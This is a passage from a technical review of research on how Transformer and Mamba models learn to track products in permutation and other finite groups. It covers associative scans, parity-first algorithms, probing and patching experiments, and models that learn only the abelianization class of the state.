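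Heo, Ngotiaoco and colleagues (2026) had mixed results with a different training setup in *Why Depth Matters in Parallelizable Sequence Models*. They trained on strings of 128 tokens, tested on 256 and counted a string as correct only if every position was right. A two-layer Mamba that allows negative multipliers scored 100% on D8 and H3, two non-commutative groups that each split into two commutative pieces. It scored 19% on S3. The two-layer model with complex multipliers, which can represent more, scored zero on all three. Shikder and colleagues likewise found that a three-layer complex model did not learn the 24 rotations of a cube, although three layers are enough to represent them.

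These failures concern solutions that work at every length, but a model can do well on its training lengths without such a solution. Jiang's standard Mamba was almost perfectly accurate on S3 at 40 tokens, but its accuracy fell to 48.2% at 120. The theorems about splitting a group are little help in predicting which layers a model would use for a method that works only at limited lengths.

### Joining stretches of the string

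The second construction, the associative scan, also works for groups that do not split. In the first layer, every position multiplies its own element by the one before it. In the second layer, it combines its result with the result two places back, and in the third, with the result four places back. For eight elements a to h, the positions then hold the following products.

| Position | Input | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
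|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | a | a | a |
| 2 | b | ab | ab | ab |
| 3 | c | bc | abc | abc |
| 4 | d | cd | abcd | abcd |
| 5 | e | de | bcde | abcde |
| 6 | f | ef | cdef | abcdef |
| 7 | g | fg | defg | abcdefg |
| 8 | h | gh | efgh | abcdefgh |

After layer 2, each of the first four positions has the product of its entire prefix, while each of the last four has the product of only the four most recent elements. At position 8, that product is efgh, which specifies how the last four operations would rearrange any starting arrangement, but not which arrangement they started from. Liu and colleagues point out that the network is composing transformations here rather than updating a state.

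State-space models also use an associative scan inside each layer to compute their memory updates in parallel on the hardware. Terzić and colleagues describe this scan, which takes about log₂ T successive steps for T tokens. Unlike the scan in the table, which spreads its steps across layers, this one completes them all within a single layer, so they do not appear in the layerwise profile.

Liu and colleagues proved that a Transformer can carry out such a scan for any system with finitely many states, using a number of layers proportional to log T. Attention picks out the earlier position, and the small network looks up the product of the two results. There are 36 pairs to look up for S3 and 3,600 for A5, and the width this requires does not grow with the length of the string.

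Diagonal state-space layers need more memory for the same depth. Heo and colleagues proved that log₂ T + 1 commutative layers are enough for any group on strings of up to T tokens, but the memory in their construction grows exponentially with T. In their experiments on A5, a five-layer Mamba with negative multipliers reached more than 90% accuracy on strings of up to 35 tokens, slightly more than the 31 that the bound guarantees. Adding layers helped until training became the obstacle, and eight layers reached only 36 tokens, although the bound guarantees 255.

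### When depth has to grow

Tracking A5 probably requires more layers as the string gets longer. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that Transformers can solve only problems in a class called TC0, and Merrill and colleagues later proved the same for Mamba and related models. TC0 contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve with gates that count their active inputs. Tracking A5 is among the hardest problems in NC1, a class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. A fixed number of Transformer or Mamba layers can therefore track A5 at every length only if the two classes are the same, which few researchers expect.

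Merrill and colleagues then trained models on their three groups of 60 elements and recorded how many layers each model needed for 90% accuracy. For Transformers and Mamba, this number grew with string length on A5, as predicted, but also on the solvable non-commutative group, which combines A4 with addition modulo 5. The paper leaves open whether the models cannot represent a fixed-depth solution for that group or can represent one but fail to learn it.

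Results on splitting groups differ by architecture. A Transformer with a fixed number of layers can represent a solution if its width may grow with the length of the string, so the difficulty is in learning it. Standard Mamba has no such solution to learn, because its positive multipliers prevent it from tracking any group with more than one element on strings of arbitrary length.

Liu and colleagues found that Transformers can learn these tasks at a single string length, 100 tokens. They trained models with 1 to 16 layers on 19 systems, including A5 and S5, the group of all rearrangements of five objects. The best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on every system, and non-commutative groups needed deeper networks. This fits both constructions, but Liu and colleagues do not claim that the trained networks use either one.

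### The cost of multiplying everything at once

A network that does not combine stretches of the string first has to multiply the whole string in one step. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) works out what this requires for two-layer networks, which have a single hidden layer. The networks receive k group elements at once and must output their product.

Each hidden unit adds up its inputs and applies a power to the sum, which produces unwanted terms along with the product of all k inputs. For two inputs, a pair of units can cancel the unwanted terms, because

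(z₁ + z₂)² − (z₁ − z₂)² = 4z₁z₂.

With k inputs, the cancellation uses all 2^k combinations of plus and minus signs. For addition modulo n, the construction needs (k + 1) · 2^(k−1) · ⌊n/2⌋ hidden units. With n = 6, that is 18 units for two inputs, 3,456 for eight and about 68 trillion for forty. The exponential growth is unavoidable in general. 2,205 training runs on addition tasks followed the predicted scaling.

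Deeper networks avoid this growth by multiplying two elements at a time. A recurrent network can do this in k steps, and a deep feedforward network can multiply pairs, then pairs of pairs, in log₂ k layers. In both, the width needed for each product does not depend on k. Marchetti and colleagues proved that these solutions exist, but not that training finds them.

An analysis of training in the two-layer networks found that they learn a group one irreducible representation at a time. A representation assigns a matrix to each group element so that multiplying the matrices of two elements gives the matrix of their product. It is irreducible if it cannot be broken into smaller representations. S3, the group of rearrangements of three objects, has three irreducible representations. The first assigns 1 to every element, the second assigns +1 to even rearrangements and −1 to odd ones, and the third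 assigns the 2 × 2 matrices that rotate and reflect an equilateral triangle.

When each element has its own input unit, the analysis assigns the sign a priority of 1 in training and the triangle matrices a priority of 2^(−(k−1)/2), where k is the number of elements in the string. The latter is 0.71 for two elements and 0.09 for eight, so the preference for learning parity first becomes much stronger on longer strings. Zhang and Li ask how far trained sequence models get beyond partial information such as parity.

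Parity can therefore appear before the full product for a reason unrelated to layers. If training stops early, a network might encode parity in all its later layers without encoding the full product in any of them.

### What each construction predicts for a probe

Suppose a network tracks S3 on strings of 40 tokens drawn at random from the whole group. If it splits the group among layers, parity is readable at every position after layer 1, and a probe for the full arrangement scores 0.20 on the chance-corrected scale, the score that knowing only parity would give. After layer 2, both parity and the full arrangement score 1.

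If the network runs a scan, the first 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 positions are correct after layers 1 to 5 respectively, and all 40 are correct after layer 6. At positions that are not yet correct, the missing early elements could be anything, so accuracy is at chance for both parity and the full arrangement.

| Construction | Quantity | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
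| Splitting the group | Parity | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Splitting the group | Full arrangement | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Scan | Parity | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Scan | Full arrangement | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Probing only for the full state cannot distinguish the constructions. A score of 0.20 for the full arrangement could mean that the layer holds parity at every position, or that it holds the whole arrangement at the first eight positions and nothing afterwards. The shape of the rise in score does not distinguish the constructions either, because a trained network may spread one piece of the group over several layers, and an attention layer may join more than two stretches at once.

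Jiang's four-layer Transformer scored 0.181, 0.285, 0.455 and 0.913 on S3 at layers 1 to 4. A scan that only joins pairs would have reached about 0.40 by layer 4, so the model must have used a faster method. The two-layer machine would have finished in layer 2. Joining four stretches at a time would give 0.10, 0.40 and 1.00 at layers 1 to 3, which is no better a match. The scores are also averages over seeds that may have learned different methods.

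Separate probes for parity and for each position would help show which method a network uses. If the network splits the group, parity becomes readable in an earlier layer than the full arrangement, and at all positions in the same layer. If it uses a scan, parity and the arrangement become readable together, in earlier layers near the start of the string and in later layers toward its end. Another probe could look for the product of only the most recent elements, such as efgh at position 8, which a scan has to compute as an intermediate step but the two-layer machine does not. A network might also combine the methods, counting swaps to get parity early and using a scan for the rest. Li and colleagues found signs of both a plain scan and this mixture in trained language models.

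## How Transformer language models compose permutations

A Transformer that splits a group among its layers can give the same answers as one that scans the string in segments, so researchers have to examine the layers to tell them apart. Li and colleagues examined the layers of language models that had learned to compose permutations of three objects (S3) or five (S5). S5 contains A5, so it doesn't break down into commutative pieces, and many other state-tracking problems can be rewritten as products in S5.

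### Models and training

For each group, Li and colleagues generated a million strings of 100 permutations and held out a tenth for analysis. The model had to output the running product after every permutation. By default, they fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a 12-layer Transformer pretrained on text, as Jiang did. They trained for 20 epochs in batches of 128, or about 140,000 steps.

To find out what influences the result, Li and colleagues also trained other sizes of Pythia and of GPT-2, an older family of language models from OpenAI. They started from both pretrained and random weights, and used up to 12 orderings of the training data.

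### Four algorithms and their signatures

The main test is a form of activation patching called prefix patching. It uses two strings that differ only in their first permutation, so their final products differ too. At one layer, the researchers copy the hidden states at positions 1 to t from the run on the first string into the run on the second. They then check whether the final answer changes to the first string's answer. If D is the log-probability of the first string's answer minus that of the second's, the score is

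(D after patching − D in the second run) / (D in the first run − D in the second run).

As the model computes, the effect of the first permutation moves toward the last position, so a patch has to extend far enough along the string to include it. How fast the effect moves depends on the algorithm.

A sequential algorithm makes one update per layer, so it advances one position per layer. A parallel algorithm finds the product at every position in a fixed number of layers, however long the string. Such an algorithm exists for S3, as in the two-layer construction, but probably not for S5. The associative algorithm is the scan, in which each layer doubles the number of positions covered. Li and colleagues also describe a parity-associative algorithm, which computes the parity of every running product in a few early layers and uses a scan to find the rest of the product.

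The table gives the shortest prefix that restores the first string's answer when the string has eight tokens, under the simplifying assumption that the parallel computation and the parity count each take one layer.

| Algorithm | Before layer 1 | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Parallel | 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Associative | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
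| Parity-associative, answers with the same parity | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Parity-associative, answers with opposite parity | 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

When the two answers have opposite parity, a patch that stops at position 4 after layer 2 restores everything except the parity, because the last position has already computed the parity from the second string. Averaged over same-parity and opposite-parity pairs, patches in this region restore about half of the answers.

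Probes should show a matching pattern. In a sequential model, the state should become readable at one more position with each layer, and in an associative model, the number of readable positions should double with each layer. In a parallel model, the state probe should be correct at every position from some fixed layer on. In a parity-associative model, the state probe should improve as it does in an associative model, while a parity probe should be perfect after a few layers.

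Pythia-160M has 12 layers, which is enough for a scan of 100 permutations (seven layers) but far too few for 99 successive updates. Failing to find a sequential algorithm in this model would therefore be weak evidence about what a Transformer with enough layers would do.

### What the trained models learned

The patching results formed two clusters for both S3 and S5, one matching the associative algorithm and the other the parity-associative algorithm. Models that differed only in the order of their training data sometimes fell into different clusters. Probing results gave the same grouping in every case. Li and colleagues found no evidence of a sequential or a parallel algorithm, even though a parallel one was possible for S3.

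Two further tests by Li and colleagues are consistent with a scan. In the first, they erased the hidden states, setting them to zero, from a chosen position up to the second-to-last. The length they could erase without changing the answer grew exponentially with depth. In the second, they erased one position at a time. Nearly every position mattered in the early layers, but those that mattered were increasingly far apart in later layers.

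The strongest attention links in the associative models also form a tree, with each layer reaching further back along the string. The tree has redundant and crossing links. Li and colleagues suspect that it is several overlapping trees, because the model has to compute an answer at every position, not just the last.

### How parity becomes readable on its own

To find the parity of a product, a model can label each permutation odd or even and solve the Parity task on the labels.

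The parity-associative models have attention heads that attend more to odd permutations than to even ones. Li and colleagues scored each head by the share of string lengths at which this difference is significant. In the S3 model, the top three heads scored 90%, 86% and 67% and were in the first two layers. In the S5 model, the top three scored 84%, 81% and 50% and were in the third and fourth layers. No head in the associative models scored above 6%. Some of these heads in the parity-associative models cover only part of the string. In one model, one head responds to odd permutations near the middle and another to those near the end.

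Other measurements also place parity in the first half of the network. In the S3 models, a probe gives the right arrangement a probability of about one third from roughly layer 2 onward, as expected if only the parity could be decoded. Patching suggests that the models determine parity at around layers 3 to 5.

*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) lists associative scans among the strategies that Transformers learn and gives parity as a simple example. But the parity-associative models seem to use a scan for everything except parity, which they compute at all positions in the same few layers.

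Near the end of the network, the hidden states of the parity-associative S3 models separate into parity and a three-valued remainder. Plotted along the directions for these two parts, the six arrangements sit at the corners of a triangular prism, with the even ones on one triangular face and the odd ones on the other. The edges between the faces pair each even arrangement with an odd one, and the pairing varies from model to model. The two parts resemble the sign and angle in the two-layer machine for S3, except that the trained models compute the three-valued part gradually.

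The hidden states of the S5 model that Li and colleagues plotted are less tidy. They are also symmetrical between even and odd permutations, but they form four clusters according to where the first object ends up, with two of the five possible places sharing a cluster. Three directions are too few to separate all 120 arrangements.

In some associative models, a linear probe can read the full state in the last layer but cannot read its parity in any layer, even though the state determines the parity. This can happen if, for example, the six arrangements of S3 sit at the corners of a regular hexagon, with even and odd arrangements alternating. A linear classifier with six classes can pick out each corner, but no straight line separates the three even corners from the three odd ones, so a two-class linear probe cannot read the parity. In other associative models, parity becomes linearly readable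 only in the last layer.

Parity can be readable in early layers, in late layers or not at all in models that learned the same task. Because parity is commutative, a model can compute it separately from the rest of the state, but training doesn't always lead it to do so.

### Training and longer strings

The two kinds of model also differ early in training. Associative models improve on parity and the full state together, while parity-associative models learn parity over all 100 positions before they learn the full state.

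As strings get longer, accuracy stays nearly perfect up to some length and then drops steeply. Li and colleagues define the cutoff as the length at which accuracy falls below 98%. The cutoff is the same for parity and the full state in associative models, but parity has a longer cutoff in parity-associative models. Associative models usually generalize better, and tend to converge faster and reach a lower loss.

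Li and colleagues trained five GPT-2 models on the first 10 permutations of each string, then on the first 25, 50 and finally all 100. Two learned the associative algorithm and three the parity-associative one. After the 25-permutation stage, all five were perfect on both parity and the full state at that length, but only the two associative models could already handle 50 permutations. Li and colleagues had expected short strings to make the parity shortcut less useful, but lengthening the strings gradually had no clear effect on which algorithm the models learned.

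### What decides the algorithm

Model size had little effect on which algorithm a model learned, but architecture and starting weights mattered much more. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two algorithms, whether or not they were pretrained. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they started from pretrained weights and the parity-associative algorithm if they started from random ones.

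For these comparisons, Li and colleagues classified each model by its cutoffs after 10,000 steps instead of waiting for the full patching and probing patterns to appear. The accuracy of the proportions therefore depends on how well early behaviour predicts the final algorithm.

Training a model to predict only the parity of the product before training it on S3 made it parity-associative, even for pretrained Pythia models, which otherwise tended to become associative. Adding a reward for making parity linearly readable in an early layer, such as layer 3, had the same effect. Models usually generalized better if that layer also had to keep the current permutation readable.

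To steer models toward the associative algorithm instead, Li and colleagues first trained them to predict the next token in artificial documents made of the six S3 permutations. Each document mixed four topics, and each topic favoured certain permutations. Models that started from random weights always learned the associative algorithm after this training, and a second set of topics gave the same result. Training on documents of uniformly random permutations had no effect.

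Li and colleagues don't explain why the topics matter, and the direction of the effect is surprising. The order of the tokens in such a document carries no information, so counting the earlier tokens helps a model predict the next one. A model also finds parity by counting, so we might have expected the documents to favour the parity-associative algorithm.

### Making a network take one step per layer

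Another experiment was designed to produce the sequential algorithm that Li and colleagues did not find. Its first task used a chain of variables, each equal to plus or minus another. The sign of the last variable depends only on how many minus signs lead to it, so the order of the steps doesn't matter. The models learned to count the minus signs, which takes one layer.

To block this shortcut, the researcher switched to D3, the group of rotations and reflections of an equilateral triangle. D3 has the same structure as S3, so the order of multiplication matters. The longest strings had six group elements, and the networks had eight layers, enough to do one step per layer. A sequential algorithm needs only a table of the 36 possible products of two elements, while memorizing the answer for every six-element string would take 6^6 = 46,656 entries.

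The input format also differs from that of Li and colleagues, with a marker between neighbouring elements and another at the end to prompt the answer. Li and colleagues gave the correct running product as a label at every position, but here the running products never appear as labels. In ordinary next-token training, the network predicts the next element, which is random, and only the last prediction requires composing the string.

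With ordinary next-token training, standard networks never learned the sequential algorithm. When only the final answer counted toward the loss, they learned part of it with some random seeds, compressed into the last three layers. Networks that reuse the same layer weights at every step usually learned the algorithm under this loss. The researcher's explanation is that the network can store intermediate results at positions the loss ignores.

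Standard networks sometimes learned most of the sequential algorithm when the researcher also gave longer strings more weight in training and switched to next-token training only after a network got every final answer right. Networks that had learned the algorithm by the time of the switch kept it.

The researcher compared one such network with another trained only on next-token prediction. To look for the running products, the researcher applied each network's output layer to its earlier hidden states. In the first network, the six successive products appeared at layers 1, 1, 3, 4, 4 and 5, though the second product was barely visible, with a probability of 26% where chance is 17%. The network therefore took roughly one step per layer.

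Zeroing hidden states gave results that support this interpretation. A sequential network needs each running product at a particular layer and not after it. Zeroing the hidden states at the markers after that layer left both networks almost perfectly accurate. Zeroing them at that layer ruined the first network's accuracy but not the second's, although the first could partly recover from losing one of the early products.

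The second network showed no running products before the final answer, which began to emerge at layer 3. The researcher concluded that the network had memorized a lookup table. The evidence would also fit an associative scan, which combines elements in pairs and so needs three layers for six elements. A search for running products would miss many of a scan's intermediate results.

### Can the signatures identify an algorithm?

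Li and colleagues describe their signatures as necessary but not sufficient. Prefix patching shows how far the effect of the first permutation has spread along the string, but not what the hidden states contain. Any algorithm that doubles the length of string it covers with each layer would produce the same pattern. Li and colleagues probed for the running product and its parity, but not for the products of shorter stretches, which would distinguish a scan. The evidence that the model combines information in a tree is therefore stronger than the evidence that each branch holds a group product.

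A trained network can also use an algorithm that is not a scan. Zhang and Li trained three-layer Transformers on D4, the eight symmetries of a square, using only two tokens, a quarter-turn r and a reflection s. D4 is not commutative, but with these two tokens three counts determine the product. If R is the number of rs so far, E the number of rs at even positions and S the number of ss, the product is

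r^((R mod 2) + 2(E mod 2)) s^(S mod 2).

For the string r s, R is 1, E is 0 and S is 1, so the formula gives rs. For s r, the quarter-turn is at an even position, so E is 1 and the formula gives r³s. This is correct because a reflection reverses the direction of a turn.

These networks were at least 99.9% accurate on strings of 100 tokens, although three layers are too few to combine 100 tokens by repeatedly merging pairs. Linear regressions recovered the counts before the last layer, with R² between 0.97 and 0.99, but probes for the counts' parity (whether they were odd or even) stayed at chance until the final layer. In the parity-associative models of Li and colleagues, by contrast, parity is readable in early layers.

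To test whether the networks use these counts, Zhang and Li made a second string by changing one token at an odd position and one at an even position. They copied the hidden states at the second string's odd positions into the run on the original string. The answer moved toward the one that the odd-position change alone would give. If the hidden states had held running products, the states after both changed tokens would have carried the effects of both changes. Zhang and Li then fixed 18 criteria in advance for two new networks. The results met all 18 on one network and 14 on the other.

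This is a parallel algorithm of the kind that Li and colleagues looked for and did not find. A non-commutative group therefore doesn't always prevent a network from counting. The formula depends on the structure of D4 and on having only these two tokens, so it doesn't work for S3, or for D4 when every element is a token.

### Replications

Zhang and Li also repeated the S3 experiment on Pythia-160M, using freshly drawn strings instead of a fixed set. By the cutoff rule, one of three randomly initialized models was parity-associative after 10,000 steps. The other two were associative, as was a fourth model that started from pretrained weights.

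A larger comparison trained the same architecture from random weights at four depths. The table shows where accuracy on the full state first fell below 98%, and how many of the eight seeds at each depth learned parity first.

| Layers | Median position of the first drop | Seeds that learned parity first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.5 | 7 of 8 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 of 8 |
| 7 | 15 | 7 of 8 |
| 12 | 39 | 7 of 8 |

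Across both experiments, 8 of the 11 twelve-layer models with random starting weights learned parity first. This agrees with the tendency Li and colleagues reported.

The positions in the table are much lower than a full scan would give. Joining stretches in pairs covers 16 tokens in four layers and 128 in seven, but the four- and seven-layer networks stayed accurate for only about 8 and 14 tokens. The figures come from 10,000 steps into a training schedule of about 148,000, so they don't rule out the networks learning a full scan later.

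The cutoff rule can also misclassify a model. Zhang and Li fine-tuned one pretrained Pythia-70M whose accuracy on both parity and the full state fell below 98% at position 8. Under this rule, equal cutoffs indicate an associative model, but this model had learned very little, and its parity accuracy from position 8 on was only 53%.

The results for S5 differ more. Li and colleagues found both algorithms. Zhang and Li trained Transformers with 4, 8 and 12 layers from random starting weights, using 36 seeds at each depth. Parity came first in 33, 28 and 31 of the 36 runs at those depths, and no run looked associative, even though the criterion required accuracy over only about 20 positions. Zhang and Li's models were much smaller and saw fresh strings throughout training, while those of Li and colleagues saw the same strings 20 times, and either difference could matter.

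Zhang and Li also ran the original S5 code once, but the model never did better than chance. They used a less precise number format that Li and colleagues reserved for models with more than 700 million parameters, so this run is not a fair replication.

*On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) suggests that Transformers trained on S5 learn largely separate solutions for each string length, and that Mamba does so to a lesser extent. This casts doubt on the idea that they learn a scan, which would share much of its work between lengths, since the product of the first four permutations is useful in every longer string. But the finding may not apply to Li and colleagues' models. The models in the 2026 paper only had to give the product of a whole string, while Li and colleagues trained theirs to answer at every position, which forces one network to handle all lengths up to 100 in a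 single pass.

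## Models that learn only part of a group's state

Most of the Transformers that Zhang and Li trained on S3 and S5 learned the parity of a product over much longer strings than they learned the product itself. Parity is only one kind of partial information, and some groups don't divide into odd and even elements. In the rest of their study, they examine which part of the state a model learns in other groups and how accurate it can be using only that part.

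### Two kinds of partial state

A subgroup is a set of operations within a group that forms a group by itself. In S3, the three rotations are a subgroup, and so is the pair "do nothing" and "swap". If H is a subgroup and q is any operation in the group, the right coset Hq contains every result of doing an operation from H and then q. The right cosets of H divide the group into classes of equal size.

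Let H be the pair "do nothing" and "swap". The coset of "rotate" contains "rotate", which takes ABC to CAB, and "swap, rotate", which takes ABC to CBA. S3 has three such cosets.

| q | Arrangements in Hq | Place of C |
|---|---|---|
| do nothing | ABC, BAC | third |
| rotate | CAB, CBA | first |
| rotate twice | BCA, ACB | second |

Knowing the coset is the same as knowing where C is. A model can update this position one token at a time, because C's new position depends only on its old position and the token. For example, if C is in first place, swapping the first two places moves it to second, wherever A and B are.

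However, knowing where each of two stretches of a string puts C is not enough to work out where the combined string puts it. Suppose the first stretch rotates ABC to CAB, and the second either swaps the first two letters or does nothing. Starting from ABC, both versions of the second stretch leave C third, so they have the same description. But after the rotation, doing nothing leaves CAB, with C first, while swapping gives ACB, with C second.

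Parity doesn't have this problem because the rotations form a normal subgroup, unlike the pair with the swap. A subgroup H is normal if, for every q, doing H's operations before q gives the same coset as doing them after q. With the pair, rotating and then swapping gives ACB, which isn't in the coset of "rotate".

Zhang and Li prove that if a model can update a partial description of the state exactly, one token at a time, the description must amount to knowing which right coset of some subgroup the state is in, as in these examples. If the model can also combine the descriptions of any two stretches of tokens, that subgroup must be normal, and its cosets form a quotient group.

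S4, the group of rearrangements of ABCD, has a coarse quotient and a finer one. The coarse quotient is parity, which divides the 24 rearrangements into two classes of 12. The finer quotient groups rearrangements by how they permute the three ways to split the objects into pairs: AB and CD, AC and BD, or AD and BC. The rearrangements permute these splits in all six possible ways, so this quotient has six classes of four and the structure of S3. The class that preserves all three splits is a normal subgroup called V4. It contains "do nothing" and the three double exchanges, such as exchanging A with B and also C with D.

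The abelianization of a group is its quotient by the commutator subgroup. Reordering a product changes the result only by an element of that subgroup, so the abelianization doesn't depend on order. In S4, the commutator subgroup is the 12 even rearrangements, so the abelianization is parity. The finer quotient of S4 does depend on order, as S3 does. Below, f is the number of group elements in each class of the abelianization, 3 for S3 and 12 for S4.

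### Knowing the class and guessing the member

In the main experiments, Zhang and Li trained four-layer Transformers with about 3.2 million parameters on strings of 100 elements drawn at random from the whole group. The models had to output the running product at every position.

The clearest example is A4, the group of 12 even rearrangements of four objects. Its abelianization divides these rearrangements into three classes of four. These models typically tracked the exact product for only about four tokens. From position 17 to 100, one model's answer was in the right class 99.96% of the time but exactly right only 24.98% of the time.

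The model's accuracy of one quarter came from guessing among the four members of the right class, not from confidently choosing the wrong member in most cases. It put only 0.05% of its output probability outside that class. Within the class, its probabilities differed from an even split by an average of 0.0002 bits, where complete confidence in one member would give 2 bits.

If the model finds the class and then guesses, its accuracy should be 1/f. The table compares this prediction with the accuracy on answers in the right class, over three training seeds for each group (two for D4).

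| Group | Elements | f | Class accuracy | Predicted accuracy within class | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4 | 8 | 2 | 99.94–99.99% | 50% | 49.95–50.05% |
| Q8 | 8 | 2 | 99.92–99.93% | 50% | 49.91–49.96% |
| S3 | 6 | 3 | 99.89–99.92% | 33.3% | 33.32–33.39% |
| A4 | 12 | 4 | 99.97% | 25% | 25.00–25.02% |
| SL(2,3) | 24 | 8 | 99.95–99.98% | 12.5% | 12.45–12.49% |
| S4 | 24 | 12 | 99.77–99.98% | 8.3% | 8.30–8.36% |
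| S5 | 120 | 60 | 79.36–99.99% | 1.7% | 1.65–1.66% |

The prediction has no free parameters, and it matches the measured accuracy to within a fraction of a percentage point in every row. Comparing A4 with SL(2,3), a group of 24 matrices, shows the effect of class size, because both groups have three classes and only the size of the classes differs. Accuracy falls from a quarter for A4 to an eighth for SL(2,3), as predicted.

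The class accuracies somewhat overstate what the models learn in the usual training time. The D4, Q8, A4 and SL(2,3) rows come from runs twice the usual length, because several models had not finished learning the class in the shorter runs. On Q8, for example, class accuracy after the usual training was between 63% and 83%, though accuracy within the class was already close to 50%.

In another test, Zhang and Li grouped together the products for which a model gave nearly the same average output, without specifying the classes in advance. In 38 of 41 Transformers, across nine groups, the resulting classes were exactly those of the abelianization. The other three models distinguished every element.

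Order dependence affects accuracy even when the number of states stays the same. D4, Q8 (the quaternion group) and C8 (addition modulo 8) all have eight elements. C8 is commutative, so each class of its abelianization has one member. The same kind of Transformer gave the exact answer 99.26% of the time on C8, but only half the time on D4 and Q8. The abelianization of A5 puts all 60 elements in a single class, and accuracy after the first few tokens was between 1.65% and 1.68%, no better than picking an element at random.

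Commutative tasks aren't always easy to learn, though. The C8 models trained on about 19 million strings. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, a six-layer Transformer needed about 2 million different strings to learn to add up to 20 numbers modulo 5 when it had to output every partial sum as it read them.

### What a model can know without the order

The product's class in the abelianization is also the most that a model can work out if it ignores the order of its inputs and uses only which elements occurred and how often. Zhang and Li prove that for strings of three or more elements, such a model can always recover a property of the product if and only if that property is the same for all members of each class.

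The classes can be multiplied in any order, so the counts determine the class of the product. For the converse, we can find strings that contain the same elements but have different products. In S3, "swap, swap, rotate" ends at CAB and "swap, rotate, swap" ends at BCA. Let x be the exchange of the last two objects. Then "x, rotate, swap" goes through ACB and BAC to ABC, while "x, swap, rotate" goes through ACB and CAB to BCA. A model that ignores order must treat CAB and BCA alike, and also ABC and BCA, so it can't distinguish the three even arrangements from one another.

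The general proof has the same form. The products xyz and xzy differ by a commutator, and x can be anything, so the model can't distinguish any element from that element times a commutator. The argument needs the third element because with only two, the products xy and yx are more closely related, and the counts can reveal more. For example, xy is the identity exactly when yx is.

This theorem concerns what a model can recover on every string. A model that ignores order could still do better than 1/f on average, because some collections of elements favour certain products. If every element in the string is "do nothing", the product is certain. Let C_t be the best average accuracy possible without order on random strings of t elements. Zhang and Li prove that C_t never rises with t, and that

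0 ≤ C_t − 1/f ≤ (1 − 1/f) √((t + 3) / 2^(t+1)).

For S3, the best possible accuracy is 63% after three elements, 38% after eight and 33.5% after 17. The limit is one third.

The proof relies on random reordering to spread the product evenly over its class. For any group, we can choose a short collection of elements whose different orderings produce every member of the commutator subgroup. When a stretch of the string contains this collection, its unknown order makes the distribution of the whole product more even. A long random string contains many such stretches, and each one shrinks the remaining unevenness by a fixed factor. A separate calculation with the group's irreducible representations gives the explicit bound. The one-dimensional representations depend only on the class, and the contributions of all the others shrink as the string grows.

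A Transformer that reaches 1/f therefore does as well on long strings as any method that ignores order can. To check whether the trained models ignore order, Zhang and Li shuffled the elements before each position and compared the outputs. In 28 models, shuffling beyond the stretch a model tracks exactly changed the output by an average of 0.001 to 0.016 bits, on a scale where 1 bit means completely different predictions. The models may still use order slightly, but it has very little effect on their predictions.

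### More layers and more training

If a model stops at the abelianization because it has too few layers, extra layers should help it distinguish the members of a class. On D4, six-layer models tracked the exact state for 5 to 12 tokens, compared with two or three for two-layer models. After that, accuracy within the class stayed at 50%, as it did in a grid of 18 runs with two to six layers, 12 of which kept the number of parameters almost constant. The extra layers mainly helped the models learn the class more reliably.

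The type of Transformer mattered more than the number of layers. Four-layer models built from GPT-2 or Llama blocks tracked D4 exactly for 15 to 24 tokens, but after that their accuracy within the class also fell to 50%.

Extra layers also lengthened the exact stretch in the larger Pythia models trained on S3, but the models guessed evenly within the class for only some seeds. Zhang and Li examined one twelve-layer model that had learned parity first and found that, beyond its exact stretch, it spread its probability almost evenly over the three arrangements with the right parity. Models that had learned something like a scan could instead be confidently wrong beyond their exact stretch, with only half of their probability on the right parity.

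Longer training didn't remove the plateau either. After 5 million updates, a four-layer Transformer on S4 tracked the state exactly for only nine tokens. Over the later positions, it got the parity right 99.67% of the time, but when the parity was right, it chose the correct permutation only 8.28% of the time, still about the one-in-twelve rate expected from guessing among permutations with that parity.

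Mamba-2 gave similar results. At the higher of two learning rates, two of the three two-layer models trained on each of D4, A4 and S4 learned the class, and their accuracy within it was within 0.1 percentage points of 1/f. On D4 at the lower learning rate, class accuracy was between 42% and 63% with two layers and at least 98.8% with four, but the extra layers did not help the models choose within the class.

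One possible obstacle is that the training signals cancel. Several strings can have products that are different members of the same class. If the model treats these strings alike, one example pushes its weights toward one member, another pushes them toward a different member, and the pushes nearly cancel. Zhang and Li measured this in nine Transformers. At position 40, the combined push was 0.8% to 3.3% of what it would have been if all the examples had pushed in the same direction. But changing the training signals to reduce the cancellation did not lengthen the exact stretch, so cancellation may not be what keeps the models on the plateau.

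### What the hidden states contain

A model's hidden states might contain information that its output doesn't show. To test this, Zhang and Li trained linear probes on the hidden states of nine Transformers, with separate probes for the class and for the member within the class. In the last layer, the probes identified the class more than 99.9% of the time. They identified the member 24.85% of the time on A4, 12.60% on SL(2,3) and 8.24% on S4, which is almost exactly chance for each group.

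Linear probes can miss information, as they missed parity in some associative models. In one D4 model, a probe for a two-valued quantity scored 51.1%, although the quantity was the product of two others that linear probes could read. The poor probe results for members therefore show only that the information isn't linearly readable. The even outputs show that the model doesn't use it to answer.

The class information usually occupies very few directions in the hidden state. Zhang and Li averaged the final hidden states at position 51 for each class, and in A4 the three averages form a rough triangle. In 39 of 40 models, copying only the part of the hidden state in these directions from one string to a second changed the second string's answer to the first string's class at least 93% of the time.

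The output is read right after this point, so the result doesn't show that the Transformer carries the class forward from position to position. To test that, Zhang and Li copied the whole hidden state at position 51 one layer earlier, so the last layer could pass the change on to later positions. At position 52, the typical model's answer matched the altered class less than 1% of the time and the original class 97% of the time. The test is imperfect because the copied state did not always change the answer even at position 51. Still, the result suggests that these Transformers recompute the class from many earlier positions instead of updating a single stored value.

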